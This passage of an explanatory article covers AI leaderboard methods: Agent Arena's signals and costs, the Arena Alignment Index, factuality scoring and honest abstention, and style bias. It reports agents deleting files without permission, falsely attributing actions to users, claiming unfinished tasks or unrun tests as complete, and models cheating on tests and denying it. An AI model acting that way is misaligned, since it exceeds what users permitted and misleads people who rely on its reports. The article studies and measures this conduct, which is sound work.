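Of the 1,000 sessions, 630 (63%) succeeded, but A's results count most in that figure because A had half the sessions. Weighting A's sessions by about 0.67, B's by 1.11 and C's by 1.67 makes each model count equally and gives a baseline of 60%. A's effect is therefore +10 points instead of +7.

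If a fourth model with an 80% success rate joined the list, the baseline would rise to 65% and A's effect would fall to +5, although A had not changed. Arena warns users about this. Like Text Arena scores, the effects are relative and do not reveal faults that all models share.

Arena repeats the calculation for every signal, averages the results with equal weights, and calls the average net improvement. It gives recent sessions more weight and publishes a 95% confidence interval with each estimate. In an October 2026 Arena table, the model with the most sessions (241,716) had a margin of at most 1.14 percentage points on any signal, while one with 7,560 sessions had a margin of 11.80 points on one of them.

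The word "causal" is justified in a limited sense, because random assignment supports the conclusion that a model caused the difference in the measured outcome, for these users and with Arena's tools. But random assignment can't make that outcome a better measure of the work. If users approve of a false report, the method will accurately estimate how much they approved of it.

### How Arena revised the signals

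Arena changed three of the five signals within two months. Two of the changes corrected the same kind of mistake.

Until 30 September, Arena's Steerability score counted only what happened after a user corrected the model. Arena explained that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that got things right at once earned no credit. For example, if model A does 90 of 100 jobs properly at the first attempt and fixes 5 of the other 10 after the user objects, it scores 50% under the old definition. If model B does only 50 properly at first but fixes 35 of the other 50, it scores 70%. The new definition counts every response that Arena can judge, so A scores 86% (95 good responses out of 110) and B scores 57% (85 out of 150). This example leaves out the extra weight that the real score gives to repeated corrections.

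Bash recovery had a similar fault, since an agent that never made an error in the terminal had nothing to recover from. The signal also counted any later successful command as a recovery, so an agent could mistype a command, list the files in a folder instead, and get credit for solving the problem. On 12 October Arena renamed the signal Bash Reliability and began to measure failures per command. Arena now uses an AI judge to determine whether a command failed and whether the agent caused the failure. The earlier fixed rules sometimes flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures, and missed errors hidden inside chains of commands.

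Both faults undid part of the benefit of random assignment, which makes all of one model's sessions comparable with all of another's. The sessions in which something went wrong aren't comparable in this way, because which sessions go wrong depends on the model. A careful model might fail only on very hard jobs, and the old signals would then compare its recovery on those with a careless model's recovery on easy ones. Arena reported that many models moved after the October change.

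By 18 November the index had four signals. Arena had renamed "Confirmed success" to "Task Completion" and dropped tool hallucination. Tool hallucination had probably stopped being informative, since one signal in the October table, almost certainly this one, put 42 of 52 models within a percentage point of the average. Arena's help page of 18 November still describes older versions of Steerability and Bash Reliability in places, so the changelog is the better source for both.

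### What still depends on the user's approval

Three of the four remaining signals depend on how the user reacts. Praise vs. complaint measures the reaction directly, and Steerability depends on whether the user accepts or rejects a response. Task Completion measures how often users confirm that a task is done, without checking the work itself. Because the signals are weighted equally, user reactions now make up 75% of the index, up from 60% when there were five signals.

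These users can still judge the work better than voters in a battle, because they can open the files or run the program. Many also keep building on the work for several turns, so a bug that someone voting quickly would miss may surface when the user adds the next feature. But users may never notice a deleted backup or a test that never ran.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Two agents each fail on 10% of tasks and do the rest properly. One admits its failures, and users mark them as failures. The other always reports success, and users believe it on four out of five failed tasks. If users approve of all the good work, Task Completion is 90% for the honest agent and 98% for the other. Averaged over four signals, that 8-point gap adds 2 points to the dishonest agent's net improvement, not counting any extra praise it receives. By comparison, two leading models, GPT-6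 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, were only 1.4 points apart in autumn 2026.

The interface asks for feedback when a task ends, but users can leave without giving any. If they tend to close the page in annoyance when an agent fails, the recorded verdicts will overstate how well agents did. This would matter little if it affected all models equally, but it might not. Users might stay to give a verdict when an agent fails with a polite explanation, but leave when one stalls.

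### Cost and time

Arena can calculate what each session cost, which a vote on the answer never measures. Cost isn't one of the signals that determine a model's rank, but the site shows it beside the score. Both figures come from Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, and the costs are medians over two weeks in autumn 2026.

| Model and effort setting | Net improvement | Cost per task |
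|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | +20.35% | $6.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | +15.15% | $4.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | +13.72% | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (Max) | +5.13% | $0.19 |
| GPT-6 Luna (Low) | −4.80% | $0.01 |

Sol came close to Astra at less than a fifth of the cost. For someone who runs thousands of tasks a month, the savings probably matter more than the difference in quality.

List prices are a poor guide to these costs, because a model with a low price can take more steps or need more rounds with the user before the result is acceptable. In the October table, a model with list prices of $4 and $20 cost $6.13 per task, while one with prices of $10 and $50 cost $3.87. The cost also depends on the harness, which is the software around the model. Arena (2026) summarized tests of 21 combinations of models and harnesses, in which the choice of harness could change the cost considerably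 even where success rates were similar. Agent Arena's costs therefore apply to Arena's own harness, and a company that runs the same model in another one may pay more or less.

In November, Arena replaced the percentages with scores that look like those in Text Arena but come from single sessions rather than battles. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models on about 1.06 million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 more than Claude Opus 5.5, with both models at their highest effort setting. A typical task cost $33.11 and took an hour with Fable, compared with $8.60 and 26 minutes with Opus.

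The two were only 4 points apart on Task Completion, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 was ahead of both. So Fable's large overall lead must come from the other signals: praise, response to corrections, and command-line errors. Whether a smoother session is worth four times the price depends on the user. Someone who only needs the task finished would learn more from the separate signals than from the overall rank.

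### The Arena Alignment Index

None of Agent Arena's signals directly covers the second agent in the tax example, which deleted the invoices and reported a success. On 8 October 2026 Arena added a separate leaderboard for such conduct, the Arena Alignment Index. At launch it compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. Arena defines three kinds of failure:

- **Unauthorized action** means going beyond what the user requested or permitted. Deleting the invoices is an example.
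- **False attribution** means ascribing something to the user that the evidence contradicts. An agent does this if it writes "I removed the login page, as you asked" to a user who never asked.
- **Deceptive completion** means presenting a task as complete when it isn't.

False attribution can make an unauthorized action look authorized. In a session of a hundred turns, a user may not remember exactly what they asked for and may accept the agent's account.

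Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and found that alignment improved from one generation to the next. Even leading models failed in serious ways, such as deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks they hadn't.

The index improves substantially on a vote because it doesn't rely on the user to notice the failure. If an agent reports that all tests passed but the record contains no command that ran a test, the report is false, even if the user was pleased. But the index is separate from the four signals used in the main agent ranking, so a model can do badly on it without directly losing a place in that ranking. A reader who looks only at the main ranking won't see the poor result.

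### How far the index can be trusted

Reading 90,000 sessions at ten minutes each would take one person more than seven years of full-time work, so measurement on this scale needs an AI judge, with people reviewing at most part of its verdicts. Defining the failures narrowly should help the judge. In the MultiChallenge tests of long conversations, AI judges agreed with human raters far more often when they had one specific question to answer.

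Even a good judge has difficulty with rare failures. If 2% of sessions contain a failure, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean sessions, it will flag 1.8% of all sessions correctly and 0.98% wrongly, so more than a third of the flagged sessions would be false alarms. People who review the flagged sessions can remove the false alarms, but they will not find the failures the judge missed. AI judges also have biases, including a preference for their own output, so their errors may affect some models more than others.

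Deciding whether an action was unauthorized requires a judgement about what the user permitted, and users are often vague. According to Arena, most opening messages hand over a whole job, and many in effect tell the agent to work autonomously. Reasonable people would disagree about whether that covers installing new software or replacing a file the user wrote. A strict rubric would favour cautious models that stop to ask, while a lenient one would favour those that continue without asking, so the order of the models could change with the rubric even if every verdict followed it correctly.

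Session length also affects the rates. If an agent oversteps in one of every 1,000 tool calls, independently each time, about 1.6% of sessions with 16 or 17 calls will contain a failure, compared with about 18% of sessions with 200 calls. Random assignment gives all models similar jobs, but some models take many more steps to do them. A rate per session counts those extra steps against a model, which is appropriate for measuring the risk of handing over a job. A rate per call would measure how likely a model is to overstep on any one call, and might rank the models differently.

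The number of sessions also limits how precisely the index can compare models. If the 27 models had equal shares of the 90,000 sessions, each would have about 3,300. A model that failed in 2% of them would have a margin of error of roughly half a percentage point, too wide to separate it reliably from one that failed in 1.5%. The index should distinguish good models from bad ones, but small differences near the top will mean little until Arena collects more data.

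Arena's sessions also differ from work inside a company. The sandbox limits what an agent can damage. When a user connects a code repository, the agent works in a copy, and its changes take effect only once the user merges them. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), connections to Gmail, Google Drive, Calendar and other services were added on 27 October, almost three weeks after the index appeared. The first 90,000 sessions therefore can't show how these models behave when connected to a user's email, where an agent might send an unauthorized message that nobody can recall.

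Some misconduct leaves no trace in the record. If an agent finds six of the nine early-repayment events in the loan agreement and calls the list complete, the record shows only that it opened the file and answered the question. A judge would have to repeat the work to find the omission. The index is probably most reliable for claims about actions, such as running a test or sending a file, and much less reliable for claims about the quality of reading or reasoning.

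### How often agents falsely report success

Arena had already noticed false reports when it launched Agent Arena. Arena found that agents usually cover all parts of a request, and when they fall short, they typically leave one part incomplete. More rarely, an agent presents the work as finished when it could have disclosed the gap. Arena calls this bluffing and considers it the more serious failure.

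An independent study from August 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real transcripts, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from the researchers' own use of coding agents. AI judges with detailed instructions looked for "overselling success", which covers overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work. This includes declaring an unfinished task done, overstating certainty and concealing an error that persists. They found severe cases in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

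This category is broader than Arena's deceptive completion because an agent can oversell work it did finish, but the 1.8% covers only severe cases in coding. The exact rates from the two projects therefore can't be used to check each other. Both projects found the behaviour in ordinary use, where nobody had designed the task to provoke it and the agent had little reason to treat the job as a test.

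Arena's design is better for comparing models than the one used in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. That paper warns that comparisons between its models are unreliable because each model worked on a different, non-random part of the data. A model might oversell more often only because its users gave it harder tasks. Arena rules out that explanation by drawing models at random.

An agent that oversold its work in 1.8% of battles would barely fall in the ratings. Under the approximation for closely matched models, it would drop by about 6 points if it lost every one of those battles. If voters noticed only one case in five, it would drop by little more than 1 point. Many people could still be affected. Arena's figures imply about 40,000 coding sessions in the week before the launch, and at the same rate roughly 700 of them would have contained a severe case.

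Checking the state of the computer is more reliable than reading what an agent wrote about it. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had access to tools, sometimes normally and sometimes while trying to make them fail. In several of the eleven case studies, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted the report. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the study can't show how often this happens.

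Asking the agent isn't a dependable way to check a suspected false report either, because it may well give another false report. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks that gave them an opportunity to cheat. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five did so and most would not admit it when asked.

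Newer models seem to be improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report in December that found the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That fits the trend across generations in Arena's index. The improvement also makes the remaining differences between models harder to measure. If severe overselling fell to 0.5% of sessions, even voters who caught every case would lower a model's score by less than 2 points. An index built on session records would need far more than 3,300 sessions per model to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from 0.4%.

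## False claims and honest abstention

Voters could catch many false statements in ordinary answers by looking them up, but few have a reason to spend the time. The Berkeley experts who rechecked early battles needed three to five minutes for each. When Arena introduced a factuality ranking in July 2026, it acknowledged that manual fact-checking is slow and that votes may not always reflect whether an answer is true.

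### Why a guess tends to win

Suppose a visitor asks when the bridge in a small town opened. One model answers 1931 and adds a sentence about the engineer, while the other answers "I don't know." The first answer is more useful if 1931 is right, but a visitor who doesn't check can't tell whether it is, and will probably choose that answer either way.

Voters who test the models with a question they can already answer will reject a wrong answer at once, and may give the other model credit for admitting it doesn't know. It is unclear how often this happens. Arena reports that responses that avoid giving information do poorly with voters, while a long answer full of facts can seem thorough and win despite its errors.

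Head-to-head voting penalizes honest abstention more than an ordinary exam does. On an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one, a wrong guess scores the same as a blank. In a head-to-head vote, a wrong guess can beat an honest "I don't know".

### Whether citations win votes

Models that search the web attach links to their claims, which should make the claims quicker to check. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether voters respond to the content of the linked pages or just to the presence of links. It used 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, collected from 18 March to 8 May 2025 in Arena's section for models with web search.

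The researchers took about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of request. An AI pipeline split the answers into individual claims, fetched the page cited for each, and recorded whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. They then added the three counts to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how each related to winning votes.

Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If these are log-odds, as is usual for this method, a model with one standard deviation more of either kind would win about 57% of the time against an otherwise equal model. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, although 800 conversations may contain too few of them to reveal a penalty. Some of the irrelevant citations pointed to loosely related pages, and others accompanied claims that went slightly beyond the source. A voter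 would have to open the link and read closely to notice either problem.

The study is correlational, so answers with many irrelevant links may have been better in some other way. But the two coefficients are nearly equal, which is hard to explain if many voters were opening the links.

Voters on a more specialised site seem more careful. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers to questions about scientific literature, found a clear preference for relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred more varied sources but fewer citations in total, and penalised answers whose inline citations did not match the reference list. That mismatch is visible in the answer itself, so it is easier to detect than a citation to a real page that does not support the claim.

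Votes carry some information about factual quality. Miroyan and colleagues ran 544 battles in Text Arena between Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search and the same model without it, and hid the citations. Overall, voters had no significant preference. On requests to look up a fact, they favoured the version with search, which typically gave precise figures, dates and names. That version was probably more accurate too, but the experiment can't show whether voters preferred it for its accuracy or its detail.

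### How Arena checks claims

Arena's factuality ranking adds a measurement that doesn't depend on the voter. Visitors can select it for Text Arena and Search Arena, but the default tables are unchanged.

Arena begins with a random sample of battles. Software extracts individual claims from both answers and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. It would keep "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but exclude a verdict on the president's performance or the invented details of a short story. A system of search agents then looks for evidence and estimates the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of carefully verified examples, so that about 80% of the claims rated 0.8 should be true.

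The next step averages the probabilities for each answer and turns the gap between the averages into a result:

factuality outcome for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B)/T))

p_A and p_B are the two averages, and T determines how large a gap must be to count as a clear win. Arena calls the result a soft outcome because it can take any value between 0 and 1. If T were 0.1, for example, an answer averaging 0.95 would score 0.73 against one averaging 0.85, but only 0.55 against one averaging 0.93. Arena chooses T so that the factuality outcomes vary as much as the human votes do.

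If an answer's score is the fraction of its claims that are true, an answer with one true claim beats an answer with nine true claims and one false one, although the second may be far more useful. Padding can also help, since adding seven obvious truths to an answer with two true claims and one false one raises its score from about 0.67 to 0.90. The score also treats all errors equally, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine.

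### Combining claims with votes

Arena fits one rating per model to the human votes and the factuality outcomes together. It chooses the ratings R that make this quantity, the composite loss, as small as possible:

loss(R) = (1 − w) × (error on human votes) + w × (error on factuality outcomes) + a small penalty

The two errors measure how badly the Bradley–Terry probabilities fit the results, and the penalty discourages extreme ratings. The weight w is 25% by default. The ranking would reflect only votes at 0% and only factuality at 100%.

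With two models and no penalty, the best-fitting chance of winning is the weighted average of the vote and factuality results. If voters choose model A over model B 60% of the time but A's average factuality outcome is 0.40, a weight of 0.75 on votes and 0.25 on factuality gives 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55. A's lead then shrinks from about 70 points to 35.

Arena says in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (July 2026) that its default factuality weight of 25% should keep unfactual models from scoring high while still respecting what people prefer. At that weight, a model that wins 55% of votes against a rival, about the gap between first and fifteenth place in Text Arena, loses its whole lead if its average factuality outcome against that rival is 0.35. A model that wins 60% of votes keeps its lead until the outcome falls to 0.20. The default can therefore easily reorder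 close competitors, but a very popular model has to be much less accurate than its rivals before it loses to them.

### What the audit found

Arena labelled more than two million claims for the launch. The figures below come from its announcement.

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Battles audited | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims labelled | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
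| Battles with at least one checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per response | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims rated true | 87% | 89% |

If 87% of claims were accurate and errors were independent, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. At 89% accuracy, about 69% of answers with ten claims would. Errors probably cluster in the worst answers, which would lower both shares. Some errors are also trivial, since Arena describes its checking as more pedantic than an average person's. Even so, voters must often choose between answers that contain mistakes. Arena also automatically sends prompts that probably need the web to Search Arena, so the Text Arena figure leaves out many of the questions a model without web access would find hardest.

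Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the factuality weight increased. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Most open models also fell, with exceptions including Mistral Medium 3.5.

Only OpenAI's flagship models had steadily become more factual while also becoming more popular with voters. Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series. Across all models, Arena found a weak positive correlation between factuality and voter scores and called them "largely orthogonal". These results describe models available in July 2026, and several of the companies have since released successors.

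Accuracy also varied somewhat by subject. Models did best on mathematics and worst on legal and government questions, where a mistake can have serious consequences and a lay voter is unlikely to spot it.

The audit misses errors that nobody can check on the public web, such as when a model misreads a contract that the visitor uploaded or claims to have run tests that it never ran. Arena lists the false claim about tests as an example of hallucination that its factuality score doesn't cover. For agents, the Arena Alignment Index can catch some of these claims.

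### The abstention rule

An answer without checkable claims has no average to compare, so Arena needed a separate rule for it.

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factuality outcome |
|---|---|
| Both | The soft outcome from the gap in averages |
| One, and its claims are true on the whole | A tie |
| One, and its claims are false on the whole | A loss for the answer that made them |
| Neither | None, and only the human vote counts |

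The rule never penalises a model for abstaining. In the earlier example, a model that answers "I don't know" gets 40% of the votes against an otherwise identical model that makes something up. Under the rule, the abstaining model wins the factuality comparison outright, so its combined result at the default weight is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55.

The same calculation gives the share of votes h at which the honest model breaks even:

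(1 − w) × h + w × 1 = 0.5, so h = (0.5 − w) / (1 − w)

| Factuality weight | Share of votes the honest model needs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% | 0% |

At 25%, the honest model needs only a third of the votes. If such prompts make up 5% of the total and the models are otherwise equal, the honest model goes from trailing by about 3.5 points on votes to leading by about 1.7.

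This calculation is a simplification, because the real ratings have to fit results among hundreds of models at once and Arena audits only a sample of battles. It also assumes that the search agents detect the fabrication. If they rate it as true, the honest model gets a tie, and its combined result falls to 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.425.

### Whether silence should cost anything

Arena never penalises silence because the factuality score should capture the harm done by confident misstatements, while the human votes should penalise unhelpful answers. This is enough to stop a model that never answers anything from ranking well. Suppose its rivals make claims that are true on the whole in 90% of battles and false in the rest, and voters choose the silent model 10% of the time. Its combined result is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1), or about 0.21, which puts it roughly 230 points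 behind. The factuality weight would have to reach about 89% before the silent model matched its rivals.

Arena says it doesn't rank models on factuality alone because a model that made no claims would avoid all false ones but be useless.

The rule is harder to defend when one model answers correctly and the other abstains. If the first gives the correct date for the bridge and the second answers "I don't know", the factuality outcome is a tie. The correct answer then earns credit only if the visitor votes for it, and the visitor may not know that it is correct. A model could also decline questions it could have answered, and this would not show up in the factuality score. The rule also doesn't distinguish "I don't know" from a safety refusal, because neither contains a checkable claim.

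One alternative is to require an answer to be complete as well as correct. Google's FACTS suite does this for questions about images (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none of the known ones, so a model fails if it declines to answer or gives a detailed answer that contains an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5 on coverage (67.7% against 59.9%) but worse on avoiding contradictions (58.8% against 64.7%), and their accuracy scores were close (46.9% and 44.1%).

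This would be difficult to copy on Arena because someone has to list the essential facts for each question in advance, and visitors write new questions all the time. Not penalizing models for leaving facts out is therefore reasonable as long as votes make up most of the score. As a result, Arena's factuality component measures how rarely a model misinforms people, but gives little information about how much the model knows.

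### Why exams encourage guessing

Tests with answer keys can measure knowledge directly, but most also reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason models still make things up.

Kalai and colleagues start with how a model first learns from text. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance in such cases. But developers judge their models mainly by tests that score answers as right or wrong. On those tests, "I don't know" scores zero, while even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01.

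Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know." The tenth gave partial credit, though its grading scale might still rank that answer below one with invented details. The researchers conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't change much while the main tests still reward guessing.

They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability q then expects this from answering:

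q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

The result is positive exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%.

Arena's composite score also implies a threshold, though Arena doesn't announce one to the models. Suppose a model's opponent has answered "I don't know", and voters prefer a guess to that answer 60% of the time, whether the guess is right or wrong. A guess that is right with probability q gets a combined result of 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.5 × q. Admitting ignorance gets 0.5, so guessing scores higher when q is above 40%. On votes alone, guessing would score higher at any level of confidence. The same is true under the composite score if voters prefer guesses two times out of three, so how strongly the ranking discourages bluffing still depends on the voters.

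### Charging for wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, charges 1 point for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. Models get no web access, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The main score is:

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

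Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A rate of 80% means that when the model didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one four times out of five.

In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36% right but came first, with a score of 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, scoring zero, would have come fourth. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

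Scores have risen considerably. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder revision, had Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, which means that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% together imply that it got about 59% right and fewer than 5% wrong. The order of the two models depends on the charge for a wrong answer:

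| Charge per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 59 |
| 1 point | 46 | 54 |
| 3 points | 2 | 45 |

Fable and Carbon would tie at a penalty of roughly half a point. Someone who checks every answer anyway may prefer Fable, which answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is probably the better choice for someone who acts on the answers without checking them. The last row is only a recalculation, and Fable might well answer fewer questions if the instructions announced a 3-point penalty.

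The hallucination rate is misleading on its own. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model of that size can answer few questions correctly, and it presumably avoided wrong answers by declining nearly all the rest.

The part of FACTS that tests knowledge without web access uses plain accuracy as its main measure, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy for it. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than GPT-5, with 57.0% right against 55.7%. But o3 declined to answer only 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%, so o3 gave wrong answers to about 41% and GPT-5 to about 31%. If each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, GPT-5 would lead by about 25 to 16 per 100 questions.

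Two smaller models differ much more. o4 mini answered 20.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 mini declined two thirds of the questions and got about 16% wrong, while o4 mini got about 69% wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, GPT-5 mini would score near zero per 100 questions and o4 mini near −49.

FACTS also publishes accuracy on attempted questions, but this measure can reward too much caution, because a model that answered only the question it was surest of could score 100%. The Aggregate Digest reported that by March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the knowledge test with 78.93% and the web-search test with 85.56%, while GPT-5.2 led the test of answers that must stay within a supplied document, with 76.17%.

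These tests and Arena's audit can give different results for the same company. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% in the first AA-Omniscience results, yet Arena found OpenAI's newer models generally more factual than Anthropic's. This may be partly because the models differ, but the questions also differ. AA-Omniscience questions cover facts that only an expert would know, so they show what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Arena checks whatever claims come up in ordinary conversations, most of which are true. A model can be reliable on everyday topics and still guess on obscure ones when it should admit it doesn't know.

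### Questions that make no sense

Sometimes the honest response is to explain that the question has no answer. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests whether chatbots do this, using 100 questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics that combine real technical terms in meaningless ways. Three AI judges rate whether each response clearly rejects the nonsense, partly recognizes it or accepts it.

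In the second version of the test, which Arena presented in 2026, the share of responses with clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first, and Claude models took the top eleven places. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, while the best results for OpenAI and Google were both 48%. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse. Gostev suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they put the extra effort into answering instead of questioning the premise.

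Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on the published responses, objects that the test combines noticing nonsense with declining to play along. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly pointed out that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term, but then built a scoring system around it, and all three judges gave the response the lowest mark. About 6% of responses with that mark contained explicit signs that the model had noticed the problem. The critique also offers a different explanation for the effect of reasoning. Outside the Claude family, reasoning tended to make responses longer, and the judges mark a response down if the answer overshadows the objection.

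The objection affects what the test measures more than which company scores higher. When Orbis moved that 6% up to the middle category, OpenAI's average rose from 0.769 to 0.782 on a scale from 0 to 2, and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. Orbis also accepts that the strict marking is defensible, because a user who receives a finished scoring system may well use it.

On Arena, the effect of pushback on the vote would depend on why the visitor asked. Someone who invents a nonsense question as a trap will vote for the model that points out the nonsense. Someone who asks in earnest believes the question makes sense, and sees one model raise objections while the other answers. The factuality audit may not correct that person's vote. Its search agents can refute a false statement about a real thing, but they may find nothing about an invented concept such as "Fiduciary Intensity". A scoring system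 for it is also mostly advice, which the audit doesn't check.

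## Style, flattery and training for the vote

Voters see an answer's length, layout and tone before they check its content. When they can't judge the content, these features may decide the vote. In *chatbot arena analysis*, a personal project from February 2026, the blogger ascl1u used eleven style features, such as word count, bullet points and hedging, to predict the winners of about 98,000 battles without considering what the answers meant. The predictions reached an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Style correlates with winning, although this may be partly because better models also write longer answers.

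### Style as a term in the formula

Arena's correction for this, style control, first appeared in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). LMSYS is the research group that ran Arena at the time. Its method treats a difference in style almost like another competitor, with a strength of its own. For length, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + γz)))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models in log-odds, where one unit equals about 174 points of Arena score. The variable z measures how much longer A's answer is in this battle, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly voters respond to length. The calculation estimates γ together with the strengths. Headings, lists and bold text each add another term of the same kind.

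The length difference is relative:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS's measure of length difference is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalizes these values, which usually means rescaling them so that one unit is one standard deviation.

Because the formula gives each model its own strength, γ comes largely from comparing battles between the same two models. If A beats B more often when A's answers are longer than usual, the calculation attributes the extra wins to length.

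In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the analysis. They had another AI model sort the tone of each response into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The last column of the table gives their estimates, converted to Arena points per unit of difference.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 | 2025 effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
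| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | +41 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | +5 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | +3 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | +2 |
| Very positive tone | | 0.029 | +5 |
| Positive tone | | 0.015 | +3 |
| Neutral tone | | −0.026 | −4 |
| Negative tone | | −0.043 | −7 |
| Very negative tone | | −0.003 | −1 |
| Emoji | | −0.004 | −1 |

Length affects votes far more than anything else in the table. An answer one unit longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time if the models are otherwise equal. Emoji make almost no difference and, if anything, reduce an answer's votes.

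In the raw results, very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles and negative ones in 78%. Most of that advantage seems to come from other things that cheerful models did well, since tone has only a small effect once the formula includes model strength and answer length. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to requests such as "Roast me", where the visitor wants an insult.

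In August 2024, style control lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

### What the correction leaves in

Style control removes the average effect of the features it measures. Suppose two models each lead a rival by 60 points before the correction, and both write answers one unit longer than the rival's. One uses the extra length to explain each step and mention exceptions, while the other repeats itself and adds invented details. With the 2024 estimate, style control subtracts about 43 points from each, leaving both with a lead of about 17. That correction is too large for the model whose extra length was useful and probably too small for the one that padded its answers.

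LMSYS acknowledged that part of the apparent effect of length may be an effect of quality, since a worked explanation of a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and better. The comparison within pairs of models doesn't solve this, because a model may write more than usual on the prompts where it has more to say. LMSYS wanted to run randomized trials in which researchers would deliberately vary length and formatting.

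The estimates also depend on which features the formula includes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with many lists also tend to be long and the coefficient then included part of the effect of length. The same can happen with anything the formula omits. If confident answers are usually longer, the length coefficient will include part of the effect of confidence, and the rest will stay in the models' scores. Correctness isn't in the formula either, which is why Arena needed a separate factuality ranking to measure it.

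### Whether people prefer to be flattered

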